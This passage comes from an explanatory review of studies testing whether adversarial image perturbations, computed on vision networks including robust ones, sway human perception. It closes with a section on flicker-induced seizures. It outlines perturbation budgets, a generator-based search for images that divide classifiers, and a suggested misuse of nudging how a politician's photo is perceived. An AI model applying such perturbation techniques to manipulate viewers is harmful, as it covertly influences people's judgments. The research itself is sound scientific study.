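That increase doesn't prove that people saw the attacker's chosen animal, because the upright perturbation might hide the parts of the picture that matter most. Veerabadran and colleagues found some sign of this when they removed the time limit. People still confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

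Elsayed and colleagues ran a better test of whether perturbations push people towards the attacker's label. They took pictures of one thing, such as an airplane, perturbed them towards one of two other classes, such as "cat" or "dog", with a budget of 40/255, and made participants choose between those two wrong answers. People picked the attacker's label significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The bias was clear when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

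With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may correct the error. Alternatively, people may have weaknesses of their own that perturbations computed on networks without such feedback don't exploit.

### Small changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, which are closer to those used against models. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Since both versions showed the same object, the object gave no reason to prefer either.

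They ran this test in three forms, with nearly 400 people in each:

- Both pictures showed a cat, one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one.
- Both showed some other object. One had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- Both showed some other object, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, participants chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one.

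In the first form, people might simply have preferred the sharper picture. In the second, they might have noticed which picture was more distorted, although a separate check suggested otherwise. The third form largely rules out both explanations, because people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on the question.

Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the version the networks favoured about 54% of the time in the first form and 56% in the other two. The effect grew with the budget but was still detectable at 2/255. At that budget, participants' choices in the third form matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations.

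A rate of 52% means two more choices in every hundred than chance would produce, on a question the picture gives no sensible answer to. When participants only had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few mistakes, even at 16/255. The perturbations therefore influence people but don't fool them the way they fool a model.

In another experiment, people found perturbations computed on vision transformers more convincing than those computed on convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer whichever picture had the stronger edges in its perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images. This fits the theory that perturbations contain real but faint patterns, which apparently affect people far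 less than they affect networks.

They also warn that someone could use the effect on a large scale. Their results suggest that an attack might make a politician's photograph look slightly more like a cat. The experiments covered only objects and animals, so they don't show whether an attack could make the politician seem more trustworthy.

### Images made with robust networks

The largest effects on people come from perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used ResNet-50 networks trained against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3, then altered photographs with perturbations of up to 30. The study recruited 119 people. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

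At the full perturbation budget, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbation was designed to suggest a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Both figures are corrected for careless answers. Showing the pictures for between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

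The controls show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Random noise of the same size did not impair people's recognition, and perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, did not make people choose that animal more often.

This budget is large by the standards of attacks on models, though Gaziv and colleagues call it low because two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, it would change every colour value by about 20 of the 255 steps. The 16/255 limit in attacks on commercial multimodal models allows an L2 norm of at most 24. An L2 budget also lets the attack concentrate its changes in part of the image, enough to draw a recognisable eye or ear.

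It is therefore debatable whether these people were fooled. If a picture of a dog now has the visible features of a crab, "crab" may be a reasonable answer. Bartoldson and colleagues met the same problem when people misread attacked CIFAR-10 images. The experiment does show that robust networks rely on many features that people also use, since following the networks' gradients produces changes that people can interpret.

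When the method started from uniform random noise, its perturbations still led people to choose the intended category 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. So noise optimised on a robust network can start to resemble an object, unlike the noise that Dujmović and colleagues optimised on ordinary networks, which meant nothing to people.

### Where robust models and people disagree

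*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), tested whether robust networks agree with people about strange images unlike any photograph, as they should if they see images the way people do. The test used controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two models disagree.

Each image came from BigGAN, a model that generates pictures from a list of numbers. An evolutionary search adjusted those numbers to minimise

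−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

Here p₁(A | x) is the first classifier's probability that image x belongs to class A, and p₂(B | x) is the second's probability that it belongs to class B. The sum is small only when the two classifiers confidently give different answers. Using a generator kept the images from turning into static, and all of them contained object-like forms.

The team used four robust ImageNet classifiers and eight classes, such as lion and race car. They kept the three most divisive images for every combination of models and classes, for a total of 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes the models had disagreed about. The table shows how often different predictors matched an individual person's choice.

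| Predictor | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Four robust classifiers, on images designed to divide them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images designed to divide other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| Majority vote of the other nine people who saw the image | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The selection of images explains much of the apparently damning result in the first row. The two targeted models gave opposite answers on every image, so each person had to agree with exactly one of them. Average agreement across the four models would therefore have been 50% whatever people chose.

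The result is still informative because the four scores could have been very different. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model whose predictions matched human judgments would have scored about 86% to 88%, which would have lowered the average of the other three to about 38%. None of the four came close to 86%. Their scores also stayed near 50% on images where all ten people agreed, and on choices people said they were certain about.

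The 17 other classifiers provide a fairer test because the team did not use them to create or select the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a distinctly machine-like way of classifying these images. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

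These numbers apply to unusual pictures chosen because models classify them differently, and agreement on ordinary photographs would almost certainly be much higher. The comparison also favours people, because the search could target a particular classifier but nobody can run it against a particular person's brain. People may have similar weaknesses that no experiment has found.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only near its training photographs. Gaziv and colleagues mostly started from photographs, while the generated images could be far from any photograph. Perturbations can also affect people even if a network shares only some of their visual features. The type of training may matter too, since Gaziv and colleagues found weaker effects with networks trained against L∞ attacks, the kind used in the 2026 study.

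### Flicker and seizures

A video of static could harm a viewer if it also flashed strongly, because flashing can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. About one person in 4,000 has the condition, according to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024). In 1997, a Japanese cartoon that alternated large red and blue fields 12 times a second sent 685 children to hospital. Such flashing makes many neurons in the visual cortex fire in step, which can set off a seizure. Some still images can also trigger seizures, especially bold, high-contrast stripes, according to *Gamma oscillations and photosensitive epilepsy* (Hermes, Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Winawer, 2017). A figure credited to Hermes and colleagues in Neuroscience News' *Why Some Images Trigger Seizures* describes noise patterns as unlikely triggers. In ordinary moving static,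 neighbouring pixels brighten and darken independently, so large areas don't flash together.

No study appears to have shown that an optimised perturbation physically harmed anyone, although the experiments described here measured people's choices and did not look for symptoms. These perturbations are designed to change a model's scores, and in a still photograph they do not flash. People have deliberately sent flashing animations to epilepsy groups and to a journalist, who had a seizure, but those attacks did not require an image classifier.
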